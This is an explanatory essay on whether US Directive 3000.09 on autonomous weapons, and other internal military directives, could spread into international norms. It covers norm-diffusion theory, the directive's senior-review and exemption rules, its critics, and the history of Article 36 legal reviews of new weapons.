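# How national directives on military AI become international norms without a treaty

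## Internal directives, international norms and how one can become the other

Defence ministries run themselves largely by directives, written orders that bind their own staff and that they can change without a legislature. Some of the most influential rules on military AI are directives. The leading example is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

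An order addressed to American officials has drawn attention abroad largely because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Whether such an order can become an international norm depends partly on what a norm is and partly on what should count as evidence that one government's rule has spread to another. Directives and norms are easier to compare using a simplified rule that nobody may field an autonomous weapon until a named senior official has approved it.

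### Whom a directive binds, and who can change it

A rule in a minister's directive binds only the staff under that minister's authority. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the reissued text of Directive 3000.09, applies to the Secretary's own office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the department's other agencies and offices, but not to the CIA. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that gap in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, and added that the United States still had no government-wide policy on these weapons and none for their use in policing or border control.

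The order does not cover private companies either. *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the Department of War's rulebook for its own directives, requires any direction to the public or to other government agencies to go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US administrative rules. Drafters must remove such material from a directive.

Under the same rulebook, the department faces few obstacles to revising a directive. A directive on a subject like this one needs the signature of the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary. Congress has no vote, although it can pass a statute that the department must follow. Each year the responsible office checks that its directives agree with the law and with the current administration's policies. The standard timetable, which excludes initial drafting, allows 160 working days for a new or reissued directive, 98 for a substantive amendment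 and 51 for a cancellation, and officials can shorten it for urgent cases. Other parts of the department may object, but the drafting office can proceed if it presents both sides of the dispute to the official who signs. The Secretary can also skip this process and make policy by memorandum, which the public cannot read on the department's website.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required three approvals, including one from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. In the 2023 text, the department reassigned that approval to the Vice Chairman, which it could do without any foreign government's agreement.

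For the same reason, the directive does not bind foreign governments. It is not addressed to them, they have not consented to it, and an American secretary has no authority over their officers. A French or Indian programme office that skipped the approval would breach no duty under the directive, whereas an American one would be disobeying its superiors.

### The same rule as treaty, custom and soft law

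If governments put the approval rule in a treaty, it would bind only the states that ratified it, and each would owe compliance to the others. No party could change the rule alone, though it could usually withdraw on the treaty's terms.

A rule of customary international law binds all states, including those that took no part in creating it, except those that objected persistently while it was forming. Such a rule arises when states follow a general practice because they believe the law obliges them to. *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, calls for separate evidence of the practice and of its acceptance as law (*opinio juris*). The UN General Assembly took note of the conclusions in 2018 and commended them to states in *Identification of customary international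 law*.

For the approval rule, the harder element of custom to show is the second, the belief that the law requires the practice. Even if a hundred ministries required a senior signature, there would be no custom if each did so because it seemed prudent. The American directive lists its approval requirement under the heading "Policy", as a supplement to the department's other policies, so it is weak evidence that the United States thinks the law requires such approval. A neighbouring paragraph does refer to a legal duty, since it requires those who authorise or operate the weapons to act in accordance with the law of war. Because one directive can contain both kinds of rule, anyone who cites it as evidence of custom has to specify which paragraph they mean.

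Internal orders can help form customary international law by serving as evidence of it. The International Law Commission accepts official publications and government legal opinions as possible evidence that a state regards a practice as law. When the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 1995) planned its study of customary rules in war, it proposed to count military manuals and the instructions that belligerents issue, alongside their conduct and diplomatic statements. One precedent is the Lieber Code, the instructions that President Lincoln signed for the Union army in the American Civil War. It became a primary source for the law of war over the next four decades, according to an account of such manuals from Chatham House, the London policy institute.

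The remaining category is soft law, which consists of written international commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations, guidelines and codes. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) place soft law on a continuum with hard law and observe that soft documents can acquire considerable force in practice. If thirty governments declared that senior officials should approve autonomous weapons, no court could enforce the declaration, but the governments would have made a promise to one another. A directive is not soft law, because it is a binding order within a ministry and makes no commitment to anyone outside it.

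### What a norm is, and how one grows

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the standard account in political science, defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm need not be law. It differs from a mere regularity because it carries a sense of "ought", so people who break it meet disapproval, or at least feel that they must explain themselves. The paper gives the example of the United States, which would not have needed to justify keeping landmines in South Korea if there had been no norm against them.

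This standard is fairly demanding. The approval rule would be a norm if a government fielded an autonomous weapon without a senior signature, other governments asked why, and it felt obliged to answer. If nobody asked, the rule would just be a habit that some ministries share. Finnemore and Sikkink also separate the existence of a norm from any change in behaviour, since otherwise nobody could ask whether norms change behaviour. States can break a norm that exists, and they can comply with one without giving anything up.

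Many international norms, including women's suffrage, began as domestic ones. Finnemore and Sikkink describe the growth of norms in three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade governments, usually through an organisation. Their model case is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker who helped to found the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. If enough states adopt the norm, a cascade follows. Other governments then adopt it with little pressure from their own citizens, because states praise those that conform and criticise those that don't, and because leaders want to look legitimate, fit in and think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm. Hardly anyone now debates, for example, whether medical staff should have immunity in war.

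The tipping point between emergence and cascade rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Twenty states accepted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Support grew much faster for a landmine ban, which about 60 states backed in May 1997. Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 states behind the Ottawa treaty that December. Which states adopt the norm also matters. Some are "critical", meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, and for a weapons rule these are chiefly the states that make or use the weapon. A promise of senior approval from a country with no autonomous weapons would therefore do little beyond adding to the count. Not every critical state has to agree, however, since the landmine norm cascaded although the United States refused to join the treaty.

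Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that no theory explains or predicts tipping, and that many norms never reach that point. Their account also may not fully fit internal directives, because their main cases are moral campaigns with victims the public could picture. A rule about which under-secretary signs a form has no obvious campaigner like Henry Dunant behind it. But they also describe a quieter route, in which new procedures gradually lead to shared expectations that nobody planned, and professions carry norms from one bureaucracy to another through training. If internal directives do become norms, they seem more likely to do so by this route.

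### Four ways in which a policy spreads

The life cycle describes states as a group, but it is less useful for explaining why a particular ministry adopts a particular rule. Research on policy diffusion, the spread of policies from one government to others, helps explain this. Norm diffusion is the same process with norms instead of policies. Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms.

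Coercion means that a stronger government, or a group of them, threatens or punishes those that refuse to comply. After the 1991 Gulf War, near-universal sanctions and intrusive inspections pressed Iraq to comply with the norms against chemical and biological weapons. Under competition, governments respond to what their rivals gain or lose by a policy, which can lead them to loosen rules as easily as tighten them. Tallberg and colleagues warn that states with less regulation may gain an edge in autonomous weapons, which would tempt others to loosen their own rules. Learning happens when a government studies another's experience and changes its mind about what works, as many armies did when they built general staffs on the Prussian model after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870–71. Under emulation, a government adopts a policy mainly to resemble a state it admires, and needs no evidence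 that the policy works. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research by Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman suggesting that developing states may buy high-tech weapons more for status than for fighting.

In practice the four mechanisms overlap. Armies that copied Prussia presumably both admired it and learned from it. The distinction still matters because each mechanism gives the adopter a different reason to keep the rule. A ministry that required senior approval under pressure from an ally may drop the requirement when the pressure stops, while one that adopted it after studying test failures still has a reason to keep it.

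### Similar rules with a common cause

All four mechanisms assume that one government's choice affected another's, which similar rules alone do not establish. Two ministries may each require a senior official's signature because both are complying with the same law. A 1977 treaty, for example, obliges its parties to check whether new weapons are lawful, and any party that takes this duty seriously will need someone to do the check and someone to sign it. The ministries may also be responding to the same technology. Every army that buys a weapon that selects its own targets faces the question of who is responsible for it, and it is unsurprising if several choose someone senior. Or both ministries may have copied a third text.

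The common-cause problem affects much of the evidence on AI rules. Tallberg and colleagues report that comparative research has found national ethical standards for AI converging. Copying could explain this, but many committees reading the same philosophers and worrying about the same failures could explain it equally well.

The suffrage research shows one way to separate foreign influence from domestic causes. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, so domestic pressure could explain every case. Afterwards, countries did so without such pressure, and foreign influence became a much better explanation. The equivalent for weapons would be a ministry that adopts an approval rule when neither its legal duties nor its arsenal gives it a reason to. Such cases are worth looking for but may be rare, because a ministry that doesn't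 expect to have autonomous weapons seldom writes rules about them.

### Five tests

Claims that a directive has "become a norm" often conflate several things that can occur separately. States can copy a directive's wording without having any procedure to implement it, and a ministry can sincerely restrain itself under a rule it devised alone. Five tests distinguish these cases.

1. Similar wording. The second text should share language with the first, and the more peculiar the shared language, the better. A common reference to the law of war shows almost nothing, because every ministry has that phrase to hand. A shared definition, with the same exceptions in the same order, is much harder to put down to chance. Even so, this test alone cannot rule out a common source.

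2. A documented link to the source. This could be a citation, a drafting record, or a statement by an official who took part. It is the most direct answer to the common-cause problem. Its weakness is that ministries do not always publish their drafts, or care to advertise whom they borrowed from, so a missing link is only mild evidence against copying.

3. A procedure with named approvers. A government that says it favours "appropriate human judgment" has adopted a sentiment. One that says which office must sign, and at what point in a weapon's development, has adopted a rule that somebody can break. The American text passes: two under-secretaries and the Vice Chairman sign before formal development, and the Vice Chairman and two under-secretaries sign again before fielding.

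4. Changed conduct. Someone should be able to point to a weapon that the rule altered, delayed or refused. The original itself has struggled here. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a Congressional Research Service report of 2019 which knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review set up in 2012, and when campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Secrecy may explain the silence. So may deterrence, if engineers avoided designs that would have needed the signatures. But a reader outside the department cannot tell either of these from a rule that had no effect.

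5. Survival after the source changes its rule. If the second government drops its version as soon as the first does, it had borrowed a policy. A copy that changes in step with the original is excellent evidence of a link and poor evidence of a norm. If the second government keeps the rule, and defends it when asked, the standard no longer depends on its author. Mere survival on paper counts for less, because ministries leave old rules in force out of inertia. And the test is available only once the source has actually moved.

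## What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires

Directive 3000.09 sets design and testing standards for a broad class of weapons. For a much narrower class, it also requires the senior review, with its two rounds of approval. Generals, journalists and campaigners have all misdescribed the directive, so anyone looking for policies modeled on it needs to know fairly exactly what it says. Two especially common mistakes are that it bans autonomous weapons and that it requires a person to approve each attack.

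### Scope

The directive applies to weapons from design and purchase through testing and use in combat. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether the force they use is lethal or non-lethal. It does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons.

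Some of these exclusions cover weapons that are not autonomous. An unguided bomb doesn't select targets, and a soldier steers a wire-guided missile all the way to its target. Mines are harder to explain that way, because they go off without further intervention by an operator, but the department has put them outside the policy along with cyber weapons. The exclusion of non-weapons may become the most important of the seven, because software that recommends targets or drafts battle plans is arguably not a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that it is unclear where AI agents of this kind would fall.

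### Who selects the target

The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself, whereas a semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target, as long as the operator decides what to attack.

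The word "intended" matters because crews fire some homing missiles towards an area, and the seeker finds the target only after launch. The directive counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will see only the targets the operator chose. The category therefore depends partly on how people use a weapon, so two identical missiles could be classified differently.

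"Operator-supervised" autonomous weapons select and engage targets by themselves, but are designed so that an operator can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. They still count as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, although supervision can exempt them from senior review.

The 2012 text caused much confusion because it left "specific target group" undefined. An operator might have "selected" every tank of one model in a province and called the weapon semi-autonomous. The 2023 text defines the term as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes or types of target. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, annotated the 2023 text line by line for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), he called this definition the most significant clarification in the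 document.

The directive does not settle every case. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The operator selected that formation, but the directive does not specify whether the swarm may now hunt for the tanks one by one, or how it would identify which tanks had belonged to the formation.

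A weapon's abilities may also exceed its permitted use. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can apparently carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous one, by design and by operating procedure. Outsiders cannot easily check a classification that rests on procedure, and a commander could change the procedure without changing the drone.

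### The two approvals

For major programmes, the first approval must come before "Milestone B", when formal development begins. For smaller ones, it must come before the equivalent stage, which follows the preliminary design review. The second approval must come before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. Research, prototypes and experiments need no senior approval, as Michael Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. However, a prototype that the military puts into operational use counts as fielded and so needs approval.

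The Department of Defense's 2012 version required the same three officials to sign at both stages. The post of under-secretary for acquisition was split in two in 2018, so the 2023 version requires one successor to sign at the first stage and the other at the second.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
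| Human judgment | A design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | A demonstration that equipment, doctrine and training together allow it |
| Limits on an attack | A design that keeps attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders intend, or else stops or asks the operator | |
| Risk to non-targets | A design and a plan for use that account for it | |
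| Failures | A design that minimises their probability and consequences | Working safeguards, and monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including against an adversary | Realistic tests, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Training | | Adequate training and doctrine, in use and under periodic review |
| Controls | | An interface that trained operators understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off |
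| AI | Plans to follow the department's AI Ethical Principles | Use consistent with those principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

That makes fourteen things to verify, up from eleven in 2012. Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (CSIS, 2022) calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz describes it as a simple checklist based on existing rules. Both descriptions can be right, because any weapons programme should be able to show most of these things. The unusual burden is having to show them twice to three of the most senior officials in the Pentagon.

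An approval covers later weapons that are substantially the same. A variant must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Before the rewrite, Allen had asked whether each retraining of a machine-learning model would restart the process. Under the 2023 text, retraining does so only if it makes the system substantially different, but the department has not set a numerical threshold for "substantial".

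### Four exemptions, and a weapon on the flow chart

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though they still go through the ordinary acquisition process and the directive's testing requirements:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in great numbers. They may select only "materiel", meaning equipment and not people.
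3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

The 2023 text includes a flow chart that puts these exemptions in order. Suppose the Army proposes a small drone that circles over an area and dives onto its target. Its software recognises one model of enemy tank, and its crew will send it to search twenty square kilometres and destroy any it finds.

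The first question in the chart is whether an earlier senior review already covers the weapon, or whether the department intends it only for semi-autonomous use. The drone is new, so no earlier approval applies, and it isn't semi-autonomous because the operator has chosen only a type of tank, which is not a specific target group. The next two questions are whether it is a supervised system defending people, or one defending uncrewed vehicles. It is neither, since it searches for tanks. The last question is whether it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and it doesn't, because it carries explosives. Because the answer to all four questions is no, the drone goes to senior review, and if the officials refuse approval, the Army may not develop or field it.

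If the operator instead selects one tank on a screen and launches the same drone at it, the drone is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even though the drone may follow the tank and choose when to dive. The first question on the chart therefore exempts it from senior review. But if the Army also intends to use the drone's search mode, the drone needs that review, however rarely crews use the mode.

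A ship's defensive gun is exempt for a different reason. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since 1980. Normally a person controls it directly, but if more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch it to a mode that engages them automatically. In that mode it is an autonomous weapon, but it needs no senior review because an operator supervises it, missiles are materiel, and it defends a crewed ship against a saturation attack. Horowitz said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

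The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is more open to abuse. Scharre points out that the department limited the exemption for defending crewed ships and bases to fast or massed attacks, but did not limit this one in the same way. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense, a defence news outlet, that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. Kallenborn imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could attack them and the people inside without senior approval.

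### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to request the waiver together. In 2023 the department changed an "and" to an "or", so any one of the four current reviewing officials can request it. The department also deleted a phrase that had exempted the legal review from the waiver.

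That deletion has a smaller effect than it appears to, because the waiver covers only the approval requirement and the section listing what reviewers must verify. The duties to test weapons, design them for human judgment and conduct legal reviews also appear elsewhere in the directive, so they still apply under a waiver. The waiver removes the obligation to satisfy senior officials that those duties have been met. Scharre calls it an escape clause from the approval process entirely, which seems right. Congress has since required the department to report each waiver.

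### What the 2023 revision changed

The department's news service, in Garamone (2023), *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that the core of the directive was unchanged. Scharre agrees that the essence of the review is much the same. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, and most of the new text is administrative detail that its predecessor largely lacked. The old version required a senior review but did not specify where programme managers should send the request, or whom they should ask if they were unsure whether they needed one.

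Requests now go to the Under Secretary for Policy. A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises programmes on whether they need a review and supports the officials who conduct it. Its members come from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff, and it has no approval power. The change with the most practical effect may be that programmes claiming an exemption must now document the claim before formal development and again before fielding. Before 2023, according to Scharre, there was no such requirement, and a weapon could pass through the whole acquisition system without anyone asking whether the directive applied.

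The revision also brought in the AI Ethical Principles that the Secretary of Defense had adopted in February 2020. Until then it had been unclear how they related to the directive. There are five:

- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
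- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and how engineers developed it, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: engineers build AI so that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

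Because these are broad enough that a programme could hardly fail them outright, the directive also instructs two offices to turn them into concrete, testable requirements.

The revision tightened some requirements and loosened others. The 2012 text required weapons to complete an attack within the time that commanders intended. The new text adds a geographic area, and Scharre infers that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space. It also adds a requirement to consider risks to non-targets. But testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as intended, where it once had to "ensure" it. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing them to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission.

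The exemption for defensive weapons also became wider. Scharre read the old one as requiring the weapon to be in the same place as the people it protected, so that somebody could shut it down by hand. The new one allows "networked defense", in which the weapon can be somewhere else. Breaking Defense interprets this as allowing the weapon to keep firing after the network fails and its remote supervisor can no longer see what it is doing. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot air-defence batteries did in 2003.

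The department also dropped a sentence requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to select new targets if communications failed. This probably matters little, because a weapon intended to select new targets when communications fail has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review anyway.

### No human in the loop

People often say that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Roughly, a human is in the loop of a semi-autonomous weapon, on the loop of a supervised autonomous weapon, and out of the loop of an unsupervised one. The directive permits all three. It does not require a "human in the loop", and Horowitz says its drafters left the phrase out on purpose.

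The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Horowitz illustrates the difference with a future air-to-air missile. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, finds an enemy aircraft and destroys it. Nobody can call it back. According to Horowitz, this meets the standard because accountable people decided to use force and to use that weapon, even though no person picked out the aircraft.

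Officials have nevertheless kept describing a stricter rule than the directive contains. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that a lethal attack on a person required a human in the decision-making process, which he thought was well within current policy. Allen corrected both in the CSIS article. Pelini's error was especially odd because the directive exempts defences against drones from senior review.

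The misunderstanding persisted after the 2023 rewrite. In June 2026 an official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The 2023 text contains no such rule. It was still in force at the time, although the president had just ordered the department to update it.

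Some of this is carelessness, but some comes from an ambiguity in the word "loop". A person always authorises the operation, so an official can honestly say that a human is in the loop, meaning the operation as a whole. A listener thinking of individual shots will take this to mean that a person approves each one, which the directive does not require. Horowitz would drop the phrase "human in the loop" for this reason, except for nuclear weapons, where the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision on their use.

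The confusion has had effects inside and outside the department. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, reports that some Pentagon leaders took the senior review to be a de facto barrier to building autonomous systems. Human Rights Watch had called the 2012 text the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Kahn attributes that reading to the directive's ten-year lifespan, which every department directive has. The mistake also makes the directive's influence abroad harder to trace, because a foreign officer who learned American policy from General Murray would have learned a stricter rule than the one in force.

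### The record of senior reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had so far "been required to undergo the Senior Review". FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that in 2022 Horowitz, by then the official in charge of the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process. So the review had apparently not approved or refused any autonomous weapons in roughly its first decade.

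The record may be empty for several reasons. Allen took it as proof of rigour, arguing that the signatures were so hard to get that nobody tried. Breaking Defense suggested that no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or that those which did had received waivers. Given the missing box in the acquisition process, a weapon may also have needed review without anyone noticing. And some engineers may have abandoned designs because, like Colonel Pelini, they thought policy forbade them, in which case the directive did change what the military built, but only because people misread it.

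Since the rewrite, the department has stopped answering questions about weapon reviews. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of requests in 2023. A spokesperson replied that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and gave no reason. That August, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the process had started but that the details were "not unclassified". This is the best public sign that senior reviews take place, but it comes from one unnamed person and does not establish that any weapon has passed.

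In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon. In July, Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no official statement denying it.

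### The objections of Human Rights Watch

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic jointly wrote a detailed critique of the 2023 text. They credit the department with taking the subject seriously and welcome the geographic limits, but find the directive inadequate. Their weaker complaints concern wording. One is that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" covers only force used "against" unintended targets, while the old one covered any force "resulting in damage" to them. They feared that harm to bystanders would no longer count. A Pentagon official replied that the department had meant to broaden the definition. The text partly supports the official, since both versions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage.

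The critics also noticed that the department had deleted several references to "control", a word American diplomats object to in international talks. The official said the department made the change for technical accuracy, because people had asked how control differed from judgment. The deleted phrases mostly concerned outsiders taking over a weapon, and the new text still guards against unauthorised interference. The word remains where it arguably matters most, in the requirement that the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon retain control over the choice of targets.

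Human Rights Watch has a stronger case when it objects that nobody can tell what level of human judgment is "appropriate", or who decides. The US position, set out in a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, is that no single level suits every weapon and battlefield. Horowitz adds that the critics' preferred standard, meaningful human control, implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. These are fair reasons not to fix one level in advance, but they leave the standard just as vague. In practice the three reviewers decide what it means for the weapons they see, and the armed services decide for the rest. The department has published none of its decisions. If it published even a few, outsiders could learn from them what "appropriate" means, as lawyers learn from cases what "reasonable" means.

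Critics also worry about the waiver. They ask the department to limit its use and conduct the reviews transparently. The directive's defenders have said little about this, although the 2023 text made a waiver easier to request.

The deepest disagreement is over whether the senior review restrains anything. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans neither, and it allows even autonomous weapons that target people if senior officials approve. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they would now know exactly which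 criteria to meet.

Horowitz accepts nearly all of this as an accurate description. Horowitz writes that no type of autonomous weapon is prohibited, and that the mistaken belief that some are has held the military back. A weapon that nobody could use lawfully would still fail the legal review, and one that did not work would fail its tests. Horowitz also expects approval to be much easier to get for a weapon that attacks ships than for one that has to determine whether a person is a combatant. On this view, a clear review should make soldiers more willing to trust the weapons that pass it.

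The two sides therefore largely agree about what the directive does. They disagree about whether a weapon can be reliable and lawful and still be one that no state should have. Human Rights Watch thinks it can, and that a machine that selects people to kill is such a weapon. The checklist for the senior review has no question that would rule out a weapon for this reason.

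## How legal review of new weapons spread

Both rounds of the senior review include a legal review, a requirement almost forty years older than the directive. The Pentagon began requiring legal reviews of weapons by internal order in 1974, and a 1977 treaty made them a duty for its parties. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but only about twenty states are known to carry out the reviews. This history provides half a century of evidence on how an internal rule and an international one can coexist.

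### Two reviews that came before the treaty

The US Department of Defense issued Instruction 5500.15, on reviewing the legality of weapons under international law, in 1974. Boulanin and Verbruggen's *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (2017), a survey of nine countries' procedures for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dates the instruction to 16 October. Sweden set up a review body, the Delegation for International Law Monitoring of Arms Projects, in the same year. The delegation now works under a 2007 government ordinance that requires the armed forces, the procurement agency and the defence research agency to report every weapon project to it.

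Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions followed in 1977. When a party to the Protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds that state, would prohibit using it "in some or all circumstances". The article does not specify who should conduct this review, or how.

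The treaty may have generalised American and Swedish practice. The dates fit with that but don't prove it. Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, finds a review obligation as early as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small explosive projectiles (Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). The Pentagon, the Swedish government and the Protocol's drafters could all have taken the idea from the Declaration.

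Influence is much easier to trace after 1977. The Netherlands created a commission in 1978 to implement Article 36. Britain set up a formal system when it ratified the Protocol in 1998, and Belgium followed in 2002. Switzerland had no systematic reviews until 2007, and Germany gave its reviews their present form only in 2015. Several of these governments needed an internal order to assign the work the treaty required, and that order sometimes came decades after the treaty. Belgium used a general order from its chief of defence, the Netherlands used a ministerial decision, and Germany used a regulation that Boulanin and Verbruggen compare to a military order.

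The United States never joined the Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it, but it has kept its own requirement for legal review of new weapons. The Defense Department cancelled the 1974 instruction in 1991 but carried the policy over into its rules on buying weapons, and the Army, Navy and Air Force wrote regulations to apply it.

### A review from start to finish

In Belgium, anyone in charge of a programme to study, develop or buy a new weapon must notify the head of the defence ministry's legal department as soon as possible. The same applies to a modification that changes what an existing weapon does. The file then goes to a six-member commission, unless the legal department concludes that the item is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. The commission consists of a legal adviser as chair, a secretary from the legal department, a military doctor, and one adviser each on the law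 of armed conflict, weapons treaties, and research and technology. The commission always asks for the manufacturer's technical description, and it can also run its own tests or use another country's results.

The commission then asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, whether it would cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, and whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts it. Lieutenant Marie Van Hoofstat, a legal adviser at the ministry, listed these legal questions at a 2016 meeting described in the ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons* (2016). According to *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, American reviewers ask much the same questions, except the one about the environment. That question reflects a rule in the Protocol, which probably explains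 why the American list omits it.

Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, so a rifle does not fail review because a soldier could shoot a civilian with it. They can find a weapon unlawful, lawful, or lawful with restrictions. Buchan gives the example of an autonomous incendiary weapon. No general rule bans incendiary weapons, but using them against people could cause unnecessary suffering, so a reviewer should approve this one only for use against structures, or vehicles with nobody in or near them.

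The Belgian commission sends its advice through the head of the legal department to the chief of defence. The advice usually has to be unanimous, but if the members disagree, it sets out each opinion. The chief of defence may ignore it but seldom does. The ministry does not classify the records, but only officials who need them may read them.

Whether a review can go beyond fairly technical questions of this kind depends partly on the Martens Clause in the Protocol. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024) treats it as a test in its own right for new weapons that no specific agreement covers. Buchan thinks state practice does not support that reading and would use the clause only to interpret other rules. The United States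 told a UN meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. On the ICRC's reading, a reviewer could reject an autonomous weapon that targets people, even a reliable one, on the ground that it is inhumane. The American reading would exclude that objection, which Human Rights Watch considers decisive, from the review.

### Dutch, Swedish and American procedures

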